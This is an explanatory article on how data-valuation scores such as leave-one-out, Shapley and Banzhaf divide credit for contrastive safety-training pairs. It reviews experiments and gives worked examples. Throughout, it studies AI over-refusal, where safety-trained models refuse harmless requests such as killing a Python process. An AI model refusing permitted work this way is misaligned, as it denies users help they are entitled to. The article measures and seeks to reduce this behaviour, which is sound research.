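# Why per-example scores undervalue contrastive and boundary training examples

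## What is a contrastive example, and what does it mean to score training data one example at a time?

Each training example for a machine-learning model pairs an input with the response the model should give. The field of data valuation tries to estimate how much each example contributes to the finished model, usually by giving each example a single number. This suits examples that contribute more or less independently, but contrastive examples don't contribute that way. A contrastive example shows where the boundary between two responses lies, and it can do that only alongside another example from just across the boundary.

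Safety training of language models is full of such cases. Developers fine-tune a chatbot (train it further) on requests matched with good responses, so that it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Suppose the data include a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) with a helpful answer, and a question about how to kill a person with a refusal. The contrast comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test prompts for catching models that refuse too much.

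The refusal alone doesn't determine which rule the model learns. It fits "refuse to help hurt people", but it also fits "refuse anything containing the word kill". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how broad the learned rule can get in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests while keeping the rest of the wording, and they fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 on the refusals alone. The model's refusal rate on those harmless rewrites rose from 3.63% to 100%.

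The permitted question alone has the opposite gap. It fits "answer anything containing the word kill", which is roughly how a model behaves before any safety training, so the example changes little. With both in the data, the shared wording stops predicting the response, because "how do I kill" now leads to an answer in one case and a refusal in the other. What still separates them is the target. (One pair can't settle everything. "Refuse if the sentence mentions a person" fits both examples too, and ruling that out takes more pairs.)

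Simple classifiers show the same effect more clearly. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews, changing only what was needed to make a negative review positive or the reverse. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of rewritten ones, where guessing would get about 50%. Trained on the rewrites, it classified 89.1% of rewrites and 62.5% of originals correctly. Training on both raised those figures to 92.0% of rewrites and 81.7% of originals. The combined set was twice as large, so some of that last gain may come from having more data, but size can't explain why training on either set alone gave poor results on the other. BERT, a larger pre-trained language model, did better when trained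 on one set and tested on the other, so the size of the effect also depends on the model.

### Pairs, boundaries and over-refusal

A contrastive pair is two training examples with near-identical inputs and different correct responses. In safety data, the model should refuse one request (the refused member) and answer the other (the permitted member). How similar the two inputs are varies a good deal. Röttger and colleagues made the smallest edits that would turn a safe prompt into a clearly unsafe one. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the topic fixed and changes what the user wants. For example, it pairs a factual question about the Australian Border Force's role in a 2020 refugee policy with a request to argue that its enforcement was malicious. Looser pairs like these give a model more surface differences it could use to tell the requests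 apart, so they probably teach it less precisely where the line between refusing and answering is.

Researchers outside safety use other names for contrastive examples. Kaushik and colleagues call them counterfactually augmented data, while Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call them contrast sets. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) treats the two as one concept, with the first name based on causality and the second on decision boundaries. They differ in practice, however, because Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets for testing models and deliberately kept them out of training.

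They also define a boundary most exactly. The local decision boundary around an input $x$ is the set of all inputs within some small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, each with its correct label. A contrast set is any sample from this set, typically of inputs whose label differs from that of $x$. They know of no satisfactory distance measure for text, so they leave closeness to expert judgement. A boundary example is an example close to the line between two correct responses, whether or not its counterpart is in the data. This line separates correct answers, and a given model's own line may be somewhere else. An adversarial edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one, which makes adversarial examples nearly the reverse of contrast sets.

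Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues, who call it exaggerated safety, found that Meta's Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of their 250 harmless prompts, including a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rose together during safety training, as one would expect when the training data include only prompts the model should refuse.

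### From sets to single scores

Methods for scoring individual examples start by scoring sets of examples. A utility function $U$ gives each subset $S$ of the training data a number $U(S)$, usually the test performance of a model trained on that subset. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, stress that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data. Because training involves chance, the same subset can score differently on different runs. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, therefore suggest treating $U(S)$ as an average over runs, though this requires more training.

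Here is an idealised utility function for the Python pair. It assumes that the test has 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless look-alikes, that the model answers every request before safety training, and that it generalises from each example as broadly as the training data allow.

| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
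| Refused member only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Permitted member only | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The marginal contribution of example $i$ to a subset $S$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins it, $U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)$. The permitted member contributes 0 when it joins the empty set and 50 when it joins a set that already holds the refused member. A scoring rule gives each example a single value, so it must use either one of these numbers or some average of them.

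The leave-one-out score picks the largest subset available. Writing $N$ for the full data and $n$ for the number of examples:

$$\phi_{\text{loo}}(i) = U(N) - U(N \setminus \{i\})$$

In words: train on everything, train again without example $i$, and see how far performance drops.

The Shapley value takes an average instead. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to share a group's winnings among its members.

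$$\phi_{\text{Shap}}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\},\ |S|=k} \left[U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\right]$$

To calculate the Shapley value of example $i$, we average what $i$ adds to all the subsets of each size $k$, then average over the sizes. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives an equivalent definition, in which the value is the average of what $i$ adds to the examples that come before it, over all possible orderings of the examples.

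Jia and colleagues and Ghorbani and Zou both applied the Shapley value to machine-learning training data in 2019, and the name Data Shapley comes from Ghorbani and Zou. Earlier work had used it to price personal data, but only with utility functions simple enough to solve by hand. What recommended it was a uniqueness result. With the utility of the empty set at zero, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

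- An example that adds the same amount to every subset gets exactly that amount.
- Two examples that are interchangeable in every subset get the same score.
- Under a weighted sum of two utility functions, scores combine with the same weights.
- All the scores together add up to $U(N)$.

Without the last condition a whole family of rules remains, the semivalues. Let $\bar\Delta_k(i)$ be the average marginal contribution of $i$ to subsets of size $k$. Then:

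$$\phi_w(i) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k\, \bar\Delta_k(i), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k = 1$$

A semivalue is a weighted average of an example's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on subset size. The Shapley value gives every subset size $k$ the same weight, $w_k = 1/n$. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on $k = n-1$. The Banzhaf value counts every subset equally, so $w_k = \binom{n-1}{k}/2^{n-1}$. For a large dataset, that puts nearly all the weight on subsets holding about half the data. Wang and Jia favour the Banzhaf value because its rankings are the most robust to noise in training. Beta Shapley has two tuning parameters that shift the weight towards small or large subsets.

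Two other kinds of score avoid retraining on many subsets. Influence functions use gradients and curvature to estimate how a chosen quantity, such as the loss on a test prompt, would change if one example were given slightly more or less weight. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) classes them as an approximation to leave-one-out. Difficulty scores rate an example by how the model behaves on it during training, for instance by the size of the model's error.

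### Why people want one number per example

Payment was an early motive for scoring training data. Jia and colleagues were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients submit medical records to the market, and analysts pay to train models on them. The four conditions make good sense as rules for dividing that money.

Per-example scores can also help find bad labels. Ghorbani and Zou inspected training examples in order of Shapley value, starting with the lowest, and found the mislabelled ones early in all three datasets. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well with logistic regression, but with the other two models they were about as good as inspecting examples at random.

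Scores are also used to choose training data, as in top-k selection, which keeps the $k$ examples with the highest individual scores. This use requires much more of the scores than the other two, and none of the four conditions implies that high-scoring examples make a good training set together.

Scoring examples one at a time is appealing mainly because it simplifies selection. Finding the best 100 of 1,000 examples directly would mean training a model on every subset of 100, or about $6 \times 10^{139}$ training runs. With one score per example, selection only requires sorting a list. Computing exact Shapley values takes at least as much computation as the direct search because the formula covers every subset, but sampling can estimate them. Jia and colleagues estimate them within a guaranteed error bound, using a number of utility evaluations that grows as $n(\log n)^2$.

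Ghorbani and Zou use a cruder shortcut. They add examples in a random order, stop once performance is close to that of the full dataset, and count the contribution of every remaining example as zero. This assumes that each addition matters less as the dataset grows. A contrastive pair can violate that assumption. If its second example comes late in the order and improves performance by less than the stopping tolerance, the method may never record the gain.

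### Worth more together, worth less together

Whether scores for single examples can substitute for a score of the whole set depends on how the examples interact. Two examples are complementary if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and redundant if they are worth less. The pair in the table above is complementary because each half adds 0 alone and the two add 50 together. Two paraphrases of the same refused request are redundant if either one alone raises a test score by 20 points and having both also raises it by 20.

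A utility function is submodular if it has diminishing returns throughout, so that an example never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. The paraphrases have diminishing returns, since the second adds 20 to an empty set but 0 once the first is there. The Python pair has increasing returns, since its permitted member adds 0 to the empty set but 50 to the set containing the refused member. One such pair is enough to make the whole utility function non-submodular.

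Whether two examples are complementary or redundant depends on the rest of the dataset. The Python pair may be strongly complementary in a small dataset but redundant in one that already has a hundred similar pairs.

### Credit, selection and the test

The claim that per-example scores undervalue contrastive examples can mean several things, and evidence for one of them isn't automatically evidence for the others.

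The claim that per-example scores undervalue contrastive examples can be a claim about credit. The Python pair adds 50 points, but neither example adds anything alone, so a scoring rule has to divide the 50 points between them. Different semivalues divide them differently, which affects how much each contributor is paid in a data market.

It can also be a claim about selection. Even a fair split of credit may lead to a poor training set, because top-k selection doesn't check whether it has kept both halves of a pair. In the idealised table, keeping only the refused member leaves the model at 50 correct, the same as before any safety training. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies on real data in which Data Shapley clearly beat random selection and others in which it did no better.

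The problem may instead be the test. Suppose it contained only the 50 harmful requests. The refused member alone would then be enough for a perfect score, and the permitted member would add nothing to any subset, so every semivalue would give it exactly zero, whatever the weights. Röttger and colleagues had the opposite problem with their harmless prompts. A model that complies with everything gets a perfect score on them, so they added 200 unsafe contrasts.

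Less extreme changes to the test matter too. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Heymann and colleagues (2025) ranked the same training examples by their value for accuracy and by their value for recall, the share of positive cases a model finds. On one dataset, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 under the Shapley value and 0.01 under Banzhaf, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

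## What do contrastive pairs teach a safety-trained model?

The idealised table for the Python pair assumed that training on one refusal makes a model refuse every look-alike, and that adding one permitted counterpart corrects this exactly. Real models don't behave so neatly, but several experiments come close to testing the same comparison. Training on refusals alone makes models refuse far too much, and adding harmless look-alikes reverses a good part of that. There is less evidence that the pairing itself matters, because most of the experiments add harmless prompts that aren't matched to specific refused ones.

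### From test sets to training data

Joshi and He found in 2022 that counterfactually augmented data, the kind of contrastive pairs Kaushik and colleagues trained on, can fail to help on text from other sources and can even make performance worse. People who edit examples tend to change the same few things, so a model trained on their edits learns to rely on those things and may ignore other evidence that is just as good. If the people rewriting film reviews mostly swapped adjectives, for instance, the model would get little practice at noticing a complaint about the plot. Safety pairs have the same weakness because they cover only the differences that somebody thought to vary.

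In safety research, XSTest uses contrastive pairs for testing, as Gardner and colleagues did. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 harmless prompts for each of ten ways a prompt can resemble a harmful one, such as double meanings, figures of speech and violence inside a video game. Most are paired with their own unsafe prompt, but in the discrimination and privacy categories two harmless prompts share one. Llama 2's mistakes clustered by type. It fully refused 24 of the 25 harmless prompts with an explicitly safe setting, such as a game, but only 3 of the 25 that asked for public information about public figures and places. Röttger and colleagues attribute these mistakes to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts too strongly to particular words. Training data can't be the whole explanation, because removing the model's original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions)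 reduced full refusals of harmless prompts from 38% to 14%.

WildJailbreak, which Jiang, Rao and colleagues released with *WildTeaming at Scale* in 2024, brought the contrast into training data on a large scale. It has 262,000 prompts with responses, including some prompts that resemble harmful ones in form but have no harmful intent. The contrast is between two types of prompt, so a harmless prompt doesn't need to be paired with a specific harmful one.

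### Training on refusals alone

López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 harmful political prompts, instructed Qwen itself to refuse each one, and kept the responses that the WildGuard classifier recognised as refusals. With one attempt per prompt, this lost 8,009 prompts, or about 20%, and those may well have been the hardest. Retrying with stronger instructions cut the loss to 79.

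After four passes over this refusal-only data, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though all the training prompts were political. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%. Few of those prompts involve political persuasion, so the model had apparently learned to refuse almost anything that sounded sensitive.

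A model trained only on refusals can quickly start refusing harmless prompts. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models on refusals alone. Three of them refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps (about 320 examples), and the other two did so within 30 steps.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two small Llama 3 models to respond safely to jailbreaks, which here are harmful requests wrapped in role-play or hypothetical stories to get past a model's safety training. The refusal rate on harmless prompts with the same kind of wrapping rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Training instead on an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts, as a control for the effects of fine-tuning itself, raised the rate by only 3 to 10 points, so the safety examples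 must account for most of the increase.

### Adding the permitted side

López-Ávila and colleagues also built pairs, using a generator that turned a harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request for information on the same topic. The target was a clear-cut harmful request in 40% of the pairs, a borderline one in 40%, and a mixture in the rest.

They then added 4,986 of the harmless counterparts to the training data. The harmful paraphrases formed a separate component, so each counterpart's closest match in training was the original harmful prompt it was based on. For the counterparts, the training objective penalised any drift from the original model's output. Since the original model rarely refuses anything, this mostly trains the model to keep answering.

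The test used 1,539 new pairs from an earlier batch of prompts. Without the counterparts, the trained model refused 32.94% of the harmless members. With them, it refused 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful members fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. For each harmful request that the model stopped refusing, then, it stopped refusing about seven harmless ones. (This comparison used a different training recipe from the one that produced 74% over-refusal on XSTest, so the pairs did not bring that 74% down to 4%.)

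A second comparison covers Qwen3-8B and a version of Qwen trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both started from a mixture that already included 5,000 general harmless examples. The counterparts were a rebuilt set, and WildGuard had checked that the responses were not refusals.

| Model and training data | Harmful members refused | Harmless members refused | XSTest harmless prompts refused |
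|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no counterparts | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with counterparts | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no counterparts | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with counterparts | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% |

The main effect is too large to be random variation in training. When López-Ávila and colleagues reran three recipes with a second random seed, refusals of the harmless members changed by at most 6.5 points. The decline in performance on the harmful side is less certain. It was 3 to 4 points in these experiments and appeared in both models, but changing the seed alone moved that measure by up to 3.1 points.

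The last column shows that the counterparts had almost no effect on XSTest, so whatever the models learned from them applied only to prompts close to these pairs. The models may not even have learned the intended distinction between explaining politics and campaigning. In both of the example pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless member is a question ("What role did...") and the harmful member is a command ("Write a compelling argument..."). If the same pattern runs through the whole set, a model could do well on the test by distinguishing questions from commands. The test wouldn't reveal this, because its pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs.

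The effect of pairing is also hard to separate from the effect of topic. The table does rule out the simplest alternative, that any harmless data would work, because Qwen's training data already included 5,000 general harmless examples when the model refused 53% of the harmless members. In related runs, the counterparts worked nearly as well without the general examples as with them. But unlike most of the general examples, the counterparts are political. A fair control would add 5,000 harmless political questions unrelated to any refused prompt, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't report one.

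### Is it the pairing or the harmless data?

Unpaired harmless data can prevent much of the over-refusal caused by training on refusals alone. After refusal-only training led models to refuse nearly everything, Zbib and colleagues mixed refusals with harmless examples from an unrelated Arabic dataset. The best mixture for each model contained 80% or 95% harmless examples. With these mixtures, the models refused 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones. Three of the five still refused more harmless prompts than before any safety training (for one Qwen model, 18.6% against 8.3%), but far fewer than after refusal-only training. No condition used matched pairs, so the experiment can't show whether pairs would have done better. It does show that comparing paired data with refusals alone would credit pairing with much of what unpaired harmless data can achieve.

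Xue and colleagues' more useful comparison was between two kinds of harmless data. They added either about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a standard collection of everyday instructions and answers, or 248 harmless rewrites of the refused requests. After training with Alpaca, an uncensored Llama 3 refused 57% of the everyday requests in the Koala benchmark and 96% of grade-school maths problems. After training with the 248 rewrites, it refused 21% and 1%.

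But the Alpaca result looks too bad to be a fair control. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and those models still answered 66–79% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which are much harder to tell from harmful requests than maths homework is. Xue and colleagues may have given the refusals too much weight.

The reinforcement-learning version is more convincing, because there the Alpaca model refused no maths problems. It still refused 67% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, which mirror harmful ones, compared with 18% for the model with matched data. But the matched data also made the model less safe. The model with matched data failed to refuse 25% of the harmful requests in the SorryBench benchmark, compared with 8% for the Alpaca model. Some of the improvement on harmless requests may therefore come from a weaker tendency to refuse anything,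 rather than a better ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

A smaller experiment by Xue and colleagues comes closest to testing pairing. They varied how similar the harmless examples were to the refused ones. One refused request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Its closest harmless version asks how to get documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o then wrote looser versions, which could omit one or more details.

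| Harmless training data | Koala requests refused | Harmful SorryBench requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Closest versions | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| One detail dropped | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Several details dropped | 60.3% | 4.2% |
| Alpaca | 57.2% | 1.4% |

Once the match loosened even slightly, the advantage over Alpaca nearly disappeared. All three sets of rewrites come from the same refused requests, so neither the amount of data nor its general topic can explain the difference. But this doesn't quite show that pairing matters, because each rewrite might work by resembling the refused requests in general, whether or not its own partner is in the training data. One could test this by keeping the rewrites and replacing their refused requests with others of the same kind, which Xue and colleagues didn't do. Such a steep drop, reported for one model on one pair of benchmarks, also needs to be replicated.

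### Contrast without matched pairs

A model can also learn from a contrast between whole groups of prompts. Lu and colleagues trace over-refusal to the similar gradients of harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and they try to separate the two before safety training. Their method, contrastive refinement, uses the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset. At a middle layer, the training loss pulls together the activations (the model's internal representations) of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups, with the strongest push on the pairs the model distinguishes least well. The layers above stay frozen. Ordinary safety training then uses the same 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals as before.

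A control version skips the contrastive stage and adds the 250 harmless prompts to the safety training data instead. XSTest isn't a fair test of the control or the contrastive version, since both trained on its prompts. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmless look-alikes, Llama 3 8B answered 59% after ordinary safety training, 59% with the 250 prompts added, and 85% with the contrastive stage. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 34%, 53% and 71%, and for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 72%, 69% and 83%. Safety on harmful prompts stayed within about two points for the two larger models and improved for the smallest. Llama lost some general knowledge, with its score on the OpenBookQA quiz falling from 45% to 39%.

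This is good evidence that explicitly comparing harmful and harmless prompts does more than adding the same harmless prompts to the data. However, the contrastive stage includes 500 harmful prompts that the control lacks, which may account for some of the gain. The experiment also does not test whether matching harmful and harmless prompts helps, because the loss contrasts every harmless prompt with every harmful one.

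In the control, Lu and colleagues added 250 harmless look-alikes with little effect, while Xue and colleagues got a large effect from 248 matched rewrites. One possible reason is that the rewrites were matched to the refused requests. Another is that they were the only harmless data in their mixture, whereas the look-alikes made up about 1% of theirs.

Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of harmless examples depends on the refused examples they are mixed with. They ranked jailbreak prompts by difficulty and trained on either the hardest half or a random half. Then they repeated both runs with an equal number of harmless prompts added, wrapped in the same sort of role-play. Both mixtures had the same harmless prompts in the same positions. The table gives refusals of new harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping.

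| Model | Jailbreaks in training | Without harmless prompts | With harmless prompts | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Hardest half | 83.8% | 49.0% | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Random half | 78.6% | 30.0% | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hardest half | 90.0% | 66.2% | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random half | 91.4% | 52.4% | 39.0 |

The same harmless prompts reduced over-refusal by 14 to 15 points more when they accompanied the random half. Gupta and colleagues used a single random seed, but a second set of harmless test prompts gave a difference in the same direction for both models. So how much these harmless prompts reduce over-refusal depends on which examples accompany them. Again, though, this is an interaction between groups, because the harmless prompts have the same style as the jailbreaks but aren't rewrites of them.

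Even in the best case here, the 8B model refused 30% of the harmless prompts, compared with 22.4% before training. Mixing in harmless prompts also weakened the defence a little. With the random half, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against the 8B model rose from 3.1% to 7.9%, still below the original 11.5%.

### Reducing over-refusal without counterparts

The argument for giving permitted counterparts a high score is weaker because there are other ways to show a model where the line lies, such as writing better refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in the training data into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons that follow it. They trained models on one part, the other, or both, always with the same 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 general examples.

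With the full refusals, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With the reasons alone it answered 71%, and with reasons that named the requested action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", it answered 80%. Mistral 7B improved from 49% to 75% and then 83%. Both models also complied with a few more harmful requests. On one benchmark, MaliciousInstruct, Llama's compliance rate rose from 2% with full refusals to 5% with reasons that named the action, and Mistral's rose from 0% to 8%.

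These gains are as large as many of those from harmless look-alikes, and they came without adding any harmless examples. This is probably because a specific reason for refusing supplies some of the information that a harmless counterpart would. A refusal that names counterfeiting leaves the model far fewer possible rules to infer than a stock refusal does. The permitted example in a pair may therefore add a lot when the refusal is stock, but much less when it is well explained.

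The answers to harmless prompts also matter. In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues kept nearly the same general harmless prompts but replaced answers from an outside dataset with Qwen's own, after checking that they weren't refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. They also tried nearly 12,000 harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording, such as a question about liquidating assets in venture capital. These boundary examples had no deliberately written partners but still reduced over-refusal on XSTest, where the political counterparts had made almost no difference.

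### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments reports a value for a single training example, such as a leave-one-out score, a Shapley value or an influence-function estimate. They add or remove whole blocks of data, such as 4,986 political counterparts or 248 harmless rewrites, and measure the effect on the model. Lu and colleagues do measure how strongly training on one prompt would affect another, but they report averages over groups of 25 prompts.

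Gupta and colleagues' difficulty ranking is the closest thing to a per-example score. For each jailbreak prompt, they sampled 64 responses from the model and measured the share that a majority of three safety classifiers judged harmful. They scored only the harmful prompts, so the ranking didn't account for how a jailbreak would work alongside harmless prompts in training. When harmless prompts were mixed in, choosing the hardest jailbreaks instead of a random selection reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the 8B model from 7.9% to 5.1%, but increased the share of harmless look-alikes it refused from 30% to 49%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random selection, which had easier prompts, may have taught the model a finer distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

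The experiments also leave out training on the harmless look-alikes alone, which is needed to measure how much the two sides depend on each other. They typically compare the original model, a model trained on refusals, and a model trained on both.

Scoring the pairs individually would be difficult even with that run. If the 28.8-point improvement on the harmless members of López-Ávila and colleagues' test pairs were split evenly among the 4,986 counterparts, each would get about 0.006 points. Changing only the random seed moved the same measure by as much as 6.5 points, so retraining the model once without a given counterpart would reveal almost nothing about its value.

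## How do leave-one-out and semivalue scores divide the value of a pair?

Contrastive pairs are hard to score even without random variation between training runs. If a developer knew exactly how well a model would perform after training on any subset of the data, the two halves of a pair would still have to share an improvement that they produce only together. Some common scores credit each half with the whole improvement, some credit each with an equal part, and some credit neither.

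### Dividends

The economist John Harsanyi found a way to separate joint value from individual value in 1959. As Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, recounts, Harsanyi assigned a dividend to every group of players in a cooperative game. Applied to training data, the dividend $d_T$ of a group of examples $T$ is what the group adds jointly, beyond everything that smaller groups inside it already add. Any utility function is then a sum of dividends:

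$$U(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} d_T, \qquad d_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, U(R)$$

In the first formula, a subset's utility is the sum of the dividends of all the groups it contains. The second formula computes dividends from utilities. For a pair, it reduces to $d_{ab} = U(ab) - U(a) - U(b) + U(\emptyset)$, which is positive if $a$ and $b$ are complementary and negative if they are redundant. In the idealised table for the Python pair, the empty set has a dividend of 50 because the model already answers the 50 harmless requests. Each half has a dividend of 0, and the pair has a dividend of $100 - 50 - 50 + 50 = 50$.

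When example $i$ joins a subset $S$, utility changes by the dividends of the groups that $i$ completes, meaning the groups whose other members are all in $S$ already. A semivalue averages this change over many subsets. So $i$'s share of a group's dividend is simply the probability that $S$ already contains the rest of the group. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, derives the share for any semivalue. For a group of $t$ examples, in the notation used earlier, it is

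$$\sum_{k=t-1}^{n-1} w_k\, \binom{n-t}{k-t+1} \Big/ \binom{n-1}{k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight on subsets of size $k$, and the ratio is the fraction of those subsets that include the other $t-1$ members.

The familiar scores can be computed without working out this sum. Leave-one-out adds $i$ when all other examples are present, so $i$ completes every group it belongs to and receives the whole dividend. The Shapley value adds examples in random order, so $i$ completes a group of $t$ examples only if it comes last among them. This has probability $1/t$, which is also the share of the dividend $i$ receives on average. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets of the other examples equally, so each other member of the group is present with probability one half. All of them are present with probability $1/2^{t-1}$, and $i$ receives that share. A first-addition score, $U(\{i\}) - U(\emptyset)$, is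 the opposite extreme from leave-one-out. It compares training on $i$ alone with no training, so it gives $i$ nothing from any group larger than one.

| Score | Share of own dividend | Each member's share of a pair | Each member's share of a group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| First-addition | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each half of the Python pair therefore gets 50 points from leave-one-out, 25 from Shapley or Banzhaf, and 0 from first-addition.

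### Example A: a pair competes with single examples

Let $a$ and $b$ be a contrastive pair worth 10 together and 0 alone. Two other examples, $c$ and $d$, add 6 and 3 regardless of what else is in the data. The empty set has a utility of zero in this and the following examples, so all four together are worth 19.

| Score | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 29 |
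| Shapley or Banzhaf | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 19 |
| First-addition | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Leave-one-out counts the pair's 10 points twice, because removing either half loses all of them. This happens with complementary data in general. Dehez notes that when a game has increasing returns throughout, each player's marginal contribution is largest when everyone else is present. Leave-one-out measures that contribution, so it overvalues the halves of a pair in this setting.

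The next table shows the utility of the set each score would select, depending on how many examples there is room for.

| Room for | Best possible | Leave-one-out | Shapley or Banzhaf | First-addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 |

If only two examples can be kept, selecting by Shapley value keeps $c$ and one member of the pair, because half credit is enough to get one member selected but not both. The resulting utility is 6, whereas the pair would have given 10 and two examples picked at random would average 6.17. Selecting by first-addition score gives 9, even though that score gives the pair no credit, because the second example selected is $d$, which is worth 3 by itself.

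Wang and colleagues explain that choosing the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley scores maximizes the sum of their scores, and that this selection assumes the sum tracks the set's utility. For $c$ and $a$, the sum is 11 but the utility is 6. The extra 5 points are $a$'s share of a dividend that the set produces only when it also includes $b$.

Ranking by leave-one-out selects the best two examples, but when there is room for only one, it selects half of the pair, which has no value alone. No ranking can be right at both sizes, because the best single example is $c$ and the best two examples don't include it.

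### Example B: each half has a copy

If we add a copy of each half, the data contain $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$, $b_2$, $c$ and $d$. Any $a$ with any $b$ adds the 10 points, but a second pair adds nothing. In safety data, the copies could be paraphrases of a refused request and of its permitted counterpart.

There are now four pairs with a dividend of 10 each. A group of three, such as $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b_1$, is still worth only 10, but it contains two pairs whose dividends add up to 20, so its own dividend is $-10$. There are four such groups. All four halves together have a dividend of $+10$, which brings the total back to 10. Since $a_1$ belongs to two of the pairs, three of the groups of three, and the group of four, its scores are:

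- Leave-one-out: $20 - 30 + 10 = 0$
- Shapley: $20/2 - 30/3 + 10/4 = 2.5$
- Banzhaf: $20/2 - 30/4 + 10/8 = 3.75$

The other three halves get the same scores. A single copy lowers the leave-one-out score from 10 to 0, because $a_2$ can fully replace $a_1$.

With room for three examples, the best choice is one $a$, one $b$ and $c$, worth 16. Leave-one-out and Shapley both rank $c$ and $d$ first, which leaves one place for a half, so their selections are worth only 9. A random choice of three would average 10.5. Banzhaf ranks all four halves above $d$, so it keeps $c$ and two halves. If ties are broken at random, the two halves are one $a$ and one $b$ with probability 2/3, and the selection is worth 16. Otherwise they are two copies of the same half, and the selection is worth 6.

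Tian and colleagues point out that a method that uses only Shapley values has to treat examples with equal scores as interchangeable, even if they have different roles. The Banzhaf selection has the same problem with its last two places. After it has kept $a_1$, the best next choice is $b_1$ and the worst is $a_2$, but all three score 3.75.

Banzhaf's advantage in this example is also fragile. If $d$ were worth 4 instead of 3, Banzhaf would select the same 6-plus-single-example set as Shapley and leave room for only one half. And the advantage disappears as the number of copies grows:

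| Examples of each half | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
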